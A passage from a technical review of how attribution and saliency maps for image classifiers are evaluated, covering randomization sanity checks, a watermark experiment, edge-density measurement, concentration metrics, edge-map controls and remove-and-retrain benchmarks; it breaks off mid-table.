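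Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argued that even a faithful map should keep some of its structure in the cascading test. They write the network as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, which keep their trained weights, and $g$ is the upper layers, which are randomized. If $\phi$ does not respond to a calm lake surface, no $g$ built on it can respond to the lake either, so a faithful map must score the lake near zero both before and after randomization. They saw this in a VGG-16 network with randomized upper layers, where lake and grass stayed dark while facial features and the outline of a fish stayed bright.

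Strong activations in $\phi$ also tend to remain important. Suppose one group of activations is at least $K$ times as large as another, and the next layer has random weights with mean zero. Binder and colleagues use the upper tail of a Cauchy distribution to bound the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a unit. With $K=10$, the bound is about 3 per cent for groups of equal size, but 25 per cent if the weaker group has a hundred times as many members. The argument is therefore less secure when an image has a few strong contours and a large area of faint texture. In networks with skip connections, which carry a signal around a layer unchanged, randomizing one layer may barely affect the output. When Binder and colleagues randomized one late layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original scores, and the maps hardly changed.

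*FedXCrop* (2026) shows why this matters for edges. It ran the cascading test on a crop-disease classifier with 40 images of apple plants and measured the rank correlations between the original and new maps.

| Layers randomized | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| And the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| And the next four blocks | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

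The drop in SmoothGrad's correlation between the second and third rows suggests that trained middle layers supplied much of the similarity, as Binder and colleagues would predict. *FedXCrop* attributes SmoothGrad's high values to low-level image structure, independent of what the classifier learned. But every row used the same images, so if their structure alone had determined the maps, the correlation would have stayed high in every row.

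Their argument is a weaker defense of guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues found almost no change in its maps even when every layer was random, which left no trained $\phi$ to preserve them. For photographs like those in ImageNet, this is still good evidence that the image and the architecture largely determine the maps.

Binder and colleagues also showed that a method can pass the test by being noisy. SSIM includes the factor

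$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random numbers have a covariance near zero, so SSIM is also near zero, which is the best possible score in this test. Plain gradients of deep ReLU networks are noisy in a similar way, and some of their success may come from that noise.

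The ranking of methods reversed when Binder and colleagues used an occlusion test. In each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the 30 patches a method ranked highest and measured how far the network's score fell. The score fell further with guided backpropagation than with plain gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. The test gives guided backpropagation limited support, however, because blurring a patch mostly removes its edges. Blurring clear sky changes almost nothing, so a method that simply found edges would have an advantage. Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomization only to check whether a method depends on the model, not to rank the methods that pass.

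Researchers still use the randomization test, but its result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomized a vision transformer for medical images and compared the model's built-in maps before and after. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, which would suggest a clear failure, but the top-scoring tenth of patches overlapped by only 11 per cent, about what chance would give. Smooth maps with no negative values almost always have a high cosine similarity, so the overlap is more informative for a summary such as concentration, which depends on the top-scoring pixels.

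*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM and reports rank correlation and HOG similarity, citing Binder and colleagues. This does not fully solve the problem, because noise also lowers rank correlation. A method can also pass trivially. In the same paper, the fully randomized ResNet-50's output no longer depended on the picture, so LIME produced a blank map, which counts as zero similarity.

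Some newer methods still fail randomization tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tested SplitLRP, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, on VGG-16 and found a rank correlation of about 1.00 between attribution maps before and after randomizing the last three layers. The paper attributes this to the method's non-negative weight matrices, which make the propagated values so large that changes in the last layers hardly affect the maps.

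### The watermark experiment

Randomized networks are unlike anything that people use. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, compared working networks that had learned different things about the same visual feature. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and added a pale, translucent logo with lettering, which covered about 12 per cent of a picture. They trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions:

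- No photograph had the watermark.
- The watermark was on 80 per cent of dog pictures and 20 per cent of cat pictures, so it was a clue to the class.
- The watermark was on half of the pictures of each class, so it carried no information about the class.

For each condition, the researchers divided the photographs in five ways, with 6,720 for training and 1,440 each for validation and testing, and trained five networks on each division. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture. Networks trained with the informative watermark had clearly learned to use it, since they scored 0.92 on test pictures where the watermark followed the same pattern as in training and 0.79 when it was equally common in both classes.

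The researchers then made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and ran five attribution methods on both. These were deconvolution (the "deconvnet" method), integrated gradients, a relative of it called Gradient SHAP, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. They took absolute values, averaged over the colour channels to get a score $a_i$ for each pixel, and calculated the relative importance of the watermarked area:

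$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{i\in W} a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} a_i}$$

$W$ is the set of 1,983 pixels that the watermark covers, and $D$ is the number of pixels in the picture. A value of 2 means a watermark pixel gets twice the average attribution. Two controls use no model and apply the same formula to the raw picture and to the output of a Laplace filter, an edge detector that compares each pixel with its four neighbours.

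The table shows the percentage of the variation in RIW that each factor explained ($R^2$) when the watermark was always in the same place.

| Map | Watermark present or absent | Informative or uninformative in training | All three training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45 | 2 | 31 |
| Integrated gradients | 64 | 2 | 11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 63 | 2 | 10 |
| LRP-ε | 67 | 3 | 8 |
| LRP-αβ | 54 | 3 | 15 |
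| Laplace filter | 39 | 0 | 0 |
| Raw picture | 51 | 0 | 0 |

For every attribution method, the presence of the watermark in the test picture explained at least 45 per cent of the variation, while whether it had been a useful clue in training explained at most 3 per cent. A researcher therefore could not conclude from a bright watermark in one of these maps that the network used it to recognise dogs. Results were similar when the watermark's position varied from picture to picture.

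Clark and colleagues conclude that what the model learned plays a negligible role compared with the salience of structures in the image, which is a stronger claim than the last column of the table supports. For integrated gradients, watermarked pictures averaged an RIW of about 2.4 in networks that had never seen the watermark and about 1.7 in networks that had seen it equally often in both classes. Seeing the watermark in training therefore halved its excess over the picture's average. The Laplace filter gives about 1.7 whatever the network has learned.

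A feature can also affect a model's output without being informative about the class. The AUROC of the networks trained without watermarks fell from 0.90 to 0.85 on test pictures in which the watermark was more common on dogs. The watermark must have changed their scores, so a faithful map should mark it. The experiment is strong evidence that these maps cannot identify informative features, but weaker evidence that they misrepresent what affects the output.

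The two $R^2$ values also depend on the size of each manipulation. Adding a logo changes a picture a lot, while moving from an even split to an 80–20 split is a moderate change in training. A second experiment by Clark and colleagues partly answers this objection. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, stored as hue, lightness and saturation, and trained some networks on data in which darkness was a clue to "animal" and brightness to "vehicle". These networks relied heavily on the clue, since their AUROC fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when darkened and brightened pictures were equally common in both classes. Yet for every method except deconvolution, the share of attribution on the lightness channel mainly followed the test picture's brightness under all three training conditions.

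### Reversing the brightness scale

The watermark brightens the pixels it covers and adds sharp edges, so either the brightness or the edges could have raised its attribution. To separate the two effects, Clark and colleagues trained new networks on the same photographs with the brightness scale reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The networks performed about as well as before. The absolute output of the Laplace filter was unchanged because the edges were the same.

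Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε now gave the watermarked area less importance when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did so in the two conditions where networks were trained on images with the watermark, and showed no clear shift in the third. This fits with these methods multiplying by the image, because a bright pixel with value 0.9 becomes 0.1 on the reversed scale, so its multiplier shrinks. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance, as an edge filter does.

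"Salience" is a slightly misleading name for the cause, since a pale logo is equally conspicuous to a viewer under both scales. For Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, how far the pixel values are from zero seems to matter more than edges, so controlling only for edges would miss most of that effect.

The Laplace filter, a control that makes its map without using the model, gave a slightly higher RIW on cat pictures (1.79) than on dog pictures (1.58), with the same watermark in the same place. RIW divides by the average over the whole picture, so more edges elsewhere in the dog pictures could produce this difference. Integrated gradients showed a smaller gap in the same direction, 1.72 for cats and 1.64 for dogs, in networks for which the watermark had been uninformative. Clark and colleagues attributed such differences to the image statistics of the two classes and did not analyse them further.

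These experiments used one type of convolutional network, kept each method's default settings, and did not test plain gradients, Grad-CAM or occlusion. Nishankar and colleagues found that rankings of attribution methods on convolutional networks do not reliably hold for vision transformers, so the size of these effects may also differ in transformers.

### Dependence on the model and freedom from edge bias

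*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the randomization checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass them and still be uninformative for the task at hand. For example, suppose an edge-biased method gives each edge pixel its signed gradient and every other pixel zero. If randomizing the weights scrambles the signs, the signed rank correlation falls to about zero and the method passes, even though all of its attribution lies on edges for any network.

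These experiments can be improved by measuring how closely an attribution map resembles the input as well as how much it depends on the model. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, randomizes all weights with five different seeds. It compares the trained model's map with the random models' maps, and both kinds of map with the input. For photographs, a researcher could compare the maps with an edge map instead of the input.

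She could also recalculate the class gap with several fully randomized networks. Suppose the gap in concentration between birds and stalls is 21 percentage points with the trained network and 17 with the random ones. Then the photographs, method and architecture can produce a gap nearly as large without any learning. If the random networks gave no gap, that would be evidence against a simple artefact of the method, but the trained network could still be applying the same rule about contours to both classes.

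## Measuring edge structure in images and classes

To find out whether one class's photographs contain more contours than another's, or contain them in different places, a researcher can start with edge density. A program blurs the image with a Gaussian filter of width $\sigma$ to suppress noise, computes the edge strength $G_\sigma(p)$ at each pixel $p$, for instance with the Sobel kernels, and counts the pixels in a region $R$ whose strength reaches a threshold $\tau$:

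$$d(R)=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{p\in R}\mathbf{1}[\,G_\sigma(p)\ge\tau\,]$$

Here $|R|$ is the number of pixels in the region, which can be the whole picture, the object or the background.

### Threshold, scale and image size

The threshold alone can determine which class is measured as having more edges. In a constructed example, strong edges have a Sobel strength of 600 and weak edges have a strength of 100. In a bird picture, 4 per cent of the pixels lie on strong edges and 26 per cent lie on the weak edges of blurred leaves. In a stall picture, 18 per cent lie on strong edges and 4 per cent on weak ones. With a threshold of 50, edge density is 30 per cent for the bird and 22 per cent for the stall. With a threshold of 200, it is 4 per cent for the bird and 18 per cent for the stall.

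Blurring removes fine texture first. A Gaussian of width $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast of smooth stripes that repeat every $T$ pixels by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}$. With $\sigma=2$, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels lose more than 99 per cent of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 32 pixels lose about 7 per cent. So a large $\sigma$ can erase the bars on a feather but leave the stripes on an awning.

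Shrinking an image increases the density of its outlines but removes fine texture. Suppose a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains 10,000 pixels of thin outline, a density of 1 per cent. Shrinking it to 250 by 250 leaves about 2,500 outline pixels out of 62,500, or 4 per cent, because the outline's length shrinks in proportion to the side of the picture, while the area shrinks with the square of the side. Texture that repeated every 4 pixels becomes too fine for the new grid and mostly disappears. If one class comes from larger original files than the other, resizing alone can create a difference in edge density. Measuring edges on the exact array that the classifier receives, after resizing and cropping, and repeating the measurement at several values of $\sigma$ and $\tau$ is safest.

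Some programs calculate the threshold from the picture. *Custom Extended Sobel Filters* (Bogdan, Bonchiş and Orhei, 2019) sets the upper threshold of the Canny detector at 70 per cent of the brightest pixel and the lower one at 30 per cent of the upper. A picture whose brightest pixel is 255 gets thresholds of about 179 and 54, and one whose brightest pixel is 128 gets about 90 and 27. This compensates for underexposure, but a single white price card in a dim picture is enough to raise both thresholds and remove edges elsewhere.

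### What each edge detector measures

The average Sobel magnitude without a threshold measures contrast, so one strong edge counts as much as several weak ones of the same length. This makes it a suitable control for attribution methods whose scores grow with contrast, such as integrated gradients with a blurred baseline.

Canny measures the length of visible lines. It keeps only the strongest pixel across each edge, then retains lines that reach the upper threshold, along with any connected pixels above the lower one. Every retained pixel counts equally, which is closer to the one-layer network described earlier, where the height of a step didn't matter once it exceeded the bias. Canny's lines are one pixel wide, but a sharp step gives a thresholded Sobel band at least two pixels wide, so densities from the two detectors are not interchangeable.

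Neither detector is good at finding the outlines of objects. Bogdan and colleagues compared the output of both with boundaries people drew on photographs in BSDS500, a standard benchmark. With 3 by 3 kernels, the F-measure on the test photographs was 0.49 for Sobel and 0.51 for Canny. Only 43 per cent of the pixels Sobel marked were on a human-drawn boundary. Wider kernels, which compare pixels further apart, raised the F-measures to 0.57 and 0.59.

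Edge detectors with nearly the same F-measure can still give very different edge densities. On the benchmark's training photographs, Bogdan and colleagues report an F-measure of about 0.55 for both a 7 by 7 and a 9 by 9 Sobel filter. The 7 by 7 filter found 80 per cent of boundary pixels with a precision of 42 per cent, and the 9 by 9 filter found 50 per cent with a precision of 61 per cent. Dividing the share found by the precision gives the number of marked pixels for each true boundary pixel. This is about 1.9 for the 7 by 7 filter and 0.8 for the 9 by 9 filter, so their edge densities differ by a factor of more than two.

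Learned boundary detectors, such as the early one by Martin and colleagues, are trained on human-drawn boundaries and suppress much of the texture. They are the best of the three for measuring whether one class has longer object boundaries. But a classifier is also most likely to use these contours, so adjusting for them risks removing a mediator. If the detector is itself a network pretrained on the classifier's training photographs, its mistakes may resemble the classifier's, which would make it a less independent control than Sobel or Canny.

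### Why one number per image is not enough

*When Deep Classifiers Agree* (2021) summed edge strength in each image, using a detector based on statistical dependencies between pixels. Cluttered images had more edges, but the edges in plain images could be more prominent, so the sums could be similar. Counting edge pixels instead of adding strengths avoids this problem, but neither total shows where the edges are.

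In each of two constructed photographs, a bird covers 20 per cent of the picture. The first shows a speckled bird against clear sky, where 40 per cent of the bird's pixels are on edges and none of the sky's are. The second shows a plain white bird among reeds, where 10 per cent of the background pixels are on edges and none of the bird's are. Both photographs have an edge density of 8 per cent. A map that assigns a value of 10 to each edge pixel and 1 to every other pixel puts 53 per cent of its attribution on the bird in the first photograph and 12 per cent in the second.

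Edge density needs separate columns in the data for the object and the background. The object's outline falls on the border between the two regions, so it helps to report a band a few pixels wide along that border as a third region.

The ratio of an object's boundary length to its area determines how much of the object lies close to its outline. For a disc of radius $r$, the ratio is $2/r$. A band three pixels wide just inside the outline takes up 51 per cent of a disc of radius 10 pixels and 12 per cent of one of radius 50 pixels. An edge-seeking method therefore makes small objects look more outline-driven than large objects of the same shape. To separate shape from size, a researcher can also record $P^2/(4\pi A)$, where $P$ is the boundary length and $A$ the area. This equals 1 for a disc of any size and about 3.9 for a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide.

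Object size should be recorded as the share of the picture the object covers, and position as the distance of its centre from the centre of the picture. Position matters because cropping can cut off objects near the border, and a map that is simply bright in the middle will put more attribution on a centred object.

### How the statistics differ between categories

*Statistics of Natural Image Categories* (Torralba and Oliva, 2003) compares the power spectra of different kinds of scene by orientation as well as frequency. Man-made scenes have relatively more power in the horizontal and vertical directions. This matters when choosing an edge formula, because the shortcut $|G_x|+|G_y|$ inflates diagonal edges and so would overstate edge strength in woodland relative to streets.

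In *Localized information is necessary for scene categorization*, Loschky and Larson (2008) tested whether people could tell natural from man-made scenes using edge information that omits the edges' locations, even if they could not use it to tell a highway from a street. They concluded that viewers need to know where things are. That result concerns human vision, but an attribution map also assigns scores to locations, which is another reason to record edges by region.

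The best figures for the photographs used to train classifiers concern object size. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) measured the average share of the picture inside the box around an object. Across 1,000 classes, this share ranged from 1.5 per cent for swimming trunks to 85.6 per cent for spider webs. A box overstates the area of thin or branching objects; most of a spider web's box, for example, is background.

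These averages depend on the dataset as well as the class. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, cats fill 46.8 per cent of the picture in PASCAL VOC, an older dataset, and 29.8 per cent in ImageNet's detection set, while birds fill 15.9 and 20.1 per cent. With the same network, the difference in spread between cat maps and bird maps may therefore be much smaller in ImageNet's detection set than in PASCAL VOC.

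Object size also differs greatly between classes in COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes. *REVISE* (2020) sorted COCO's objects by size into five groups of equal number. The group of largest objects held 77 per cent of airplanes and 73 per cent of pizzas, compared with the 20 per cent expected if size did not depend on class. Whole-image edge density is a poor measure for COCO because most pictures contain several kinds of object. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) reports an average of 3.5 categories and 7.7 objects per picture. Only 10 per cent of COCO pictures contain a single category, compared with over 60 per cent in ImageNet and PASCAL VOC. Most of the edges in a picture labelled "pizza" may therefore belong to cutlery and people.

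Two other sources report measures closer to edge density. *Panoptic Edge Detection* (2019) counted annotated boundary pixels for the 150 categories of ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes, and walls had by far the most. These counts are totals for the dataset, so they partly reflect how often walls appear. *Understanding top-down attention using task-oriented ablation design* (Bickford Smith, Luo and colleagues, 2021) gives scores for clutter and object size for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The clutter score is a count of distracting objects found by an object detector, so a bare brick wall would add nothing to it despite having many edges. The scores can help a researcher choose roughly comparable classes, but none of these sources gives edge density by class, so she will have to measure it in her own photographs.

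### How summaries of attribution maps respond

The Gini index measures how unequally a map distributes its attribution. For $D$ pixels with non-negative scores $a_1\le a_2\le\dots\le a_D$, it is

$$\mathrm{Gini}=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{D}(2i-D-1)\,a_i}{D\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i}$$

It is 0 when every pixel has the same score and close to 1 when one pixel has all of the score. Entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ with $p_i=a_i/\sum_j a_j$, is instead highest when the map is uniform, where it equals $\ln D$.

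Both measures respond to edge density, but not always in the expected direction. The table shows their values for the constructed map, in which edge pixels score 10 and all others score 1. The entropy values are for a map of 100 pixels, where the maximum is 4.61.

| Edge density | Share on top 5 per cent of pixels | Gini index | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent (bird) | 34.5 per cent | 0.29 | 4.18 |
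| 30 per cent (stall) | 13.5 per cent | 0.51 | 4.05 |
| 60 per cent | 7.8 per cent | 0.34 | 4.30 |

The bird map is more concentrated than the stall map when measured by the share on the top 5 per cent of pixels, but less concentrated when measured by the Gini index or entropy. All three calculations are correct. The top share depends on how many pixels have similarly high scores, whereas the Gini index compares the bright group with everything else. In this example, the Gini index rises with edge density up to about 24 per cent and then falls, so a linear adjustment for edge density would miss much of the relationship.

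Object size separately affects sparseness scores such as the Gini index. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (Klotz, Burgert and Demir, 2025) studies classifiers for satellite and aerial pictures, where a class such as forest can fill the frame. In one forest picture, an occlusion map marked the trees almost evenly and had a Gini index of 0.08, while a map from layer-wise relevance propagation marked a small area and had an index of 0.47. (The paper's printed formula has an extra factor of $D-1$ in the denominator, which would make these values impossible.) Klotz et al. consider the first map accurate and the second misleading, but a sparseness score ranks the second higher.

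This example compares two methods on one picture, so it does not measure a difference between classes, but the same reasoning applies to comparisons between classes. If the evidence for forest is throughout the image, a faithful map should be spread out, and it will score worse on complexity than a faithful map of a small building. The Gini index describes this spread correctly, but it is a mistake to treat spread as a defect in the explanation or as proof that the network handles forests by a different rule.

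The share of attribution inside the object's mask has the opposite bias. It favours large objects, because even a uniform map places attribution on the object in proportion to its area. Klotz and colleagues point out that a related score, the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall inside the mask, is always 1 when the class fills the picture, even for an arbitrary map. Dividing by the object's area corrects for this advantage but limits the maximum score for large objects. The maximum is 1.17 for an object that covers 85.6 per cent of the picture and 67 for one that covers 1.5 per cent. Attribution outside the mask may also be correct, because a network can recognise a ship partly by the sea.

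### Normalising each map separately

Software often rescales each map before displaying or averaging it, which can remove the difference a researcher wants to measure. Dividing each map by its total makes the average score $1/D$ for every photograph, so the class gap in average magnitude is zero. Dividing by the maximum makes the average depend on a single pixel, so one extreme score in a bird map makes the rest of the bird look unimportant.

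Klotz and colleagues describe an image for which a network gave farmland and urban land similar scores. Layer-wise relevance propagation divides roughly the same total among the pixels of each class. Because the farmland was larger, its pixel scores reached only 0.02, against 0.18 for the urban land. Scaling both maps to run from 0 to 1 hides this ninefold difference, which came from area rather than the importance of the class.

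Leaving the maps unscaled does not solve the problem, since their totals then reflect how high a score the network gives each class. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, think a score of 5 in one sample is only partly comparable to a 5 in another, because they saw large variation in their earlier experiments. They used artificial data built from logical rules, so the extent of the problem in photographs is uncertain, but it is reasonable not to assume that scores are comparable there.

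Multiplying all scores by a constant does not change top shares, the Gini index, entropy or mask shares, but subtracting the minimum, as scaling to the range 0 to 1 does, changes them all. In the constructed edge maps, this scaling turns the scores of 10 and 1 into 1 and 0. The Gini index then rises from 0.29 to 0.95 for the bird and from 0.51 to 0.70 for the stall, which reverses the class gap. Reports of such gaps should therefore state whether the scores were signed or absolute, what was subtracted from them and what they were divided by.

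### The edge alignment score

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics*, introduced an attribution method that follows a path produced by a generative flow model, which gradually turns noise into an image. Among their measures is the edge alignment score (EAS), which tests whether a map changes where the image does. Let $e_p$ be the size of the change in the image $I$ at pixel $p$, and $s_p$ the size of the change in the attribution map $\phi$ there. Then

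$$\mathrm{EAS}(\phi,I)=\frac{\sum_p s_p\,e_p}{\sum_p s_p+10^{-12}}$$

This score is the average edge strength of the image, weighted towards the places where attribution changes. The tiny constant prevents division by zero. Multiplying the attribution map by a constant leaves the score almost unchanged, but doubling the contrast of the image doubles the score.

A high value means that changes in the map tend to fall on strong edges in the image, but the attribution itself may lie elsewhere. A map that is evenly bright inside a bird's outline and dark outside changes only at the outline, so it scores highly even though most of its attribution is in the interior. A LIME map could similarly score highly because of its superpixel borders. A high value also does not show that the network used the edges. Zhang and colleagues say that the score measures visual alignment, not causal relevance, and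 they report it alongside tests that delete pixels.

The score also depends on how much of a picture is covered by edges. Suppose edges have a strength of 0.4, flat areas have zero, and edges cover 5 per cent of a bird picture and 30 per cent of a stall picture. A noise map that ignores the edges scores about 0.02 for the bird and 0.12 for the stall, while a map that changes only at edges scores 0.4 for both. A stall map can therefore score much higher than a bird map without following the edges. An unrelated map is expected to score the picture's average edge strength, so that average should appear next to the EAS.

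Structure-aware total variation, from the same paper, has a related bias. It sums the changes in the map, weighting each by $e^{-10e_p}$ so that changes near image edges add little to the total. Lower values are meant to indicate less noise. In the constructed pictures, the same noise scores about a quarter lower on the stall than on the bird because more of it falls on edges.

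## Scoring an edge map as if it were an explanation

The edge-map control measures how high a score edges alone could produce, which edge statistics don't show. A researcher runs an edge map through the same scoring program as the attribution maps and compares the results. An edge map is one kind of detector-blind control, a map made without using the model. ("Detector" here means the model under study, not the edge detector.) Random noise and a bright blob in the middle of the picture are two others. If an attribution map scores no higher than these controls, its score is not evidence that it reflects the model.

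### Building a fair comparison

As with edge density, the edge map should come from the exact array that the model receives. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that shrinks each photograph until its shorter side is 336 pixels and keeps only the central square. Their scoring program at first stretched each map over the whole photograph instead of that square. The edge map scored 0.417 for overlap with the target regions, while the researchers' region ensemble, a combination of three attribution maps, scored 0.398. After they placed the maps over the square, the ensemble scored 0.489 and the edge map 0.389.

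The edge map also needs the same resolution as the attribution maps. Kuturin and colleagues used maps of 24 by 24 cells, so they pooled the Sobel magnitude over areas of the picture. Pooling changes what the control measures, because a cell full of moderate texture can outscore a cell crossed by one sharp outline. The brightest cell may therefore not contain the strongest edge.

The edge map and the attribution map need the same smoothing because some tests give blurry maps higher scores. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished attribution maps without using the model again, and most of the benchmark scores improved. If a researcher compares a blurred attribution map with a sharp edge map, the attribution map may score higher only because of the blur.

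To match the edge map's sparsity to the attribution map's, a researcher can rank the pixels in both maps by value, then give the strongest edge pixel the highest attribution score, the next strongest the second highest, and so on. The edge map then contains the same values as the attribution map, in different places. This is useful for scores such as the share of attribution inside an object. It doesn't work for measures of concentration, such as the top share and the Gini index, because they depend only on the values and would be identical for both maps. For those measures, the edge map has to keep its own values.

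She then scores both maps for every photograph and averages the differences:

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\big(s(A_i)-s(E_i)\big)$$

$A_i$ and $E_i$ are the attribution map and edge map of photograph $i$, $s$ is the score, $C$ is the number of independent groups of photographs, and $n_c$ is the number of photographs in group $c$. Pairing the maps removes variation caused by some photographs being easier than others. To estimate the uncertainty in $\Delta$, a researcher can bootstrap it by drawing $C$ groups at random with replacement, recalculating $\Delta$, and repeating this a few thousand times. The middle 95 per cent of the results form the interval.

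Grouping matters because near-duplicate photographs are not independent evidence. Kuturin and colleagues had 368 edited pictures of only 217 distinct scenes. Resampling scenes instead of pictures widened the intervals by 5 to 64 per cent.

### The Sobel filter in the remove-and-retrain benchmark

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues made early use of an edge-map control on large datasets in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), ranks the pixels of every training and test picture by attribution, replaces a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures. If accuracy falls a lot, the removed pixels held information that the new network could not find elsewhere.

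Hooker and colleagues retrained the network because networks perform poorly on altered pictures if they have not seen such pictures in training. A ResNet-50 was 76.7 per cent accurate on ImageNet. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of pixels in the test pictures alone, accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. When they also trained the network on pictures altered this way, accuracy was 63.5 per cent, so most of the drop came from the network's unfamiliarity with such pictures, not from lost information.

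They compared the attribution methods with a random ranking and with a Sobel edge map. The table shows accuracy in per cent after removing 90 per cent of pixels, averaged over five networks. Lower accuracy is better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each noisy gradient map before averaging.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Sobel edge map | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
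| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |

The Sobel map outperformed all three single-map methods on every dataset, although it uses no information from the network. The random noise control outperformed the Sobel map in this benchmark.

Hooker and colleagues write that the single-map methods did no better than the Sobel map at any share of pixels removed. But in their full results, with 10 per cent removed, guided backpropagation beat the Sobel map on all three datasets, by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. The comparison was also uneven, because they ranked attribution scores with their signs, which put strongly negative pixels last, while Sobel magnitudes are never negative. When they squared the scores before ranking, the single-map methods did slightly better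 than noise.

The Sobel map may have lost to noise because removing pixels along edges leaves a grey pattern that traces those edges, which a retrained network can learn to use. The result therefore does not show that edges are unimportant for recognising objects. The experiment did not test this explanation, but a second version of the benchmark also suggests that the shape of the removed area matters. In that version, Hooker and colleagues kept only the top 10 per cent of pixels, so higher accuracy was better. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation did best of the methods in the table, with 71.0 per cent, followed by integrated gradients, plain gradients, the Sobel map at 65.8, noise at 63.6 and SmoothGrad-Squared at 63.3. They considered this version worse at telling methods apart, but the near-reversal of the ranking makes it hard to treat either result as a general measure of quality.

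### What later work found about retraining

Song and colleagues removed pixels from CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs, in two ways that ignore the model: they deleted either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area. With half of each image removed, networks retrained on the scattered deletions reached 71 per cent accuracy, while those retrained on the rectangles reached 28 per cent. A rectangle can hide a whole head or wing, but scattered deletions usually leave neighbouring pixels with similar colours. An attribution method that produces compact blobs therefore has an advantage in this benchmark, even if it places them arbitrarily.

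To test this on real attribution maps, they applied a Gaussian blur or a max-pooling filter to each map before ranking its pixels. Neither filter can add information about the model. If $Z$ stands for the model and attribution method, $A$ for the map, $\tilde A$ for the filtered map and $X$ for the picture, then the data processing inequality gives

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Yet blurring improved the benchmark score in 76 of 81 comparisons and max-pooling in 74. In ROAD, a later variant of the benchmark designed to reduce such problems, the counts were 78 and 76. The counts include small improvements, and the comparisons share datasets and methods, so they are not 81 independent results.

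A blurred map can still be a better guide to important regions than a noisy one, because averaging neighbouring pixels removes noise. The inequality doesn't rule this out; it shows only that a map can score better on a benchmark without containing more information about the model. Song and colleagues prove this with a two-pixel image in which each pixel is randomly 0 or 1 and the label is the value of the first pixel. One map marks whichever pixel the model supposedly uses, which is the second pixel half the time, so removing the marked pixel often leaves the label readable. Another map marks the first pixel whatever the model does, so removing the marked pixel always makes the label unreadable. The second map scores better even though it contains no information about the model.

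An edge map can score well in remove-and-retrain because the benchmark measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, had already warned that retraining can make a network use parts of the picture that the original ignored. A good score therefore shows that edges carry class information that is hard to replace, but not that the original network used them.

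### An edge map that finds edited objects

Kuturin and colleagues tested their controls on an existing model without retraining it. The model classifies photographs in marketplace reviews as real or AI-generated. It combines a frozen vision transformer with 44 hand-designed image statistics and a small trained network that produces the score. The dataset contained 186,527 images, with the real photographs stored as WebP and the generated ones as JPEG. Early versions of the model learned this difference in format, so the researchers re-encoded both classes the same way before training the final version.

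They made 18 maps for each of 200 real photographs in which an editing tool had changed one region, and for each of 60 fully generated images. Three of the maps were controls: noise, a centred blob and an edge map. For the edited photographs, they knew which region the tool had been asked to change, so they could check whether each map highlighted it. The pointing game counts how often a map's brightest point falls inside that region. Average precision measures how well the map ranks pixels inside the region above pixels outside it.

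In their causal test, they blurred the picture in steps, following each map's ranking from the top 15 per cent to the whole area, and averaged the fall in the model's raw score. The table gives each map's advantage over noise in this test, with 95 per cent intervals. Attention rollout and integrated gradients are described earlier.

| Map | Pointing game | Average precision | Causal advantage, edited | Causal advantage, generated |
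|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.075 | 0.170 | – | – |
| Centred blob | 0.560 | 0.462 | +0.037 [−0.055, +0.098] | −0.058 [−0.120, −0.002] |
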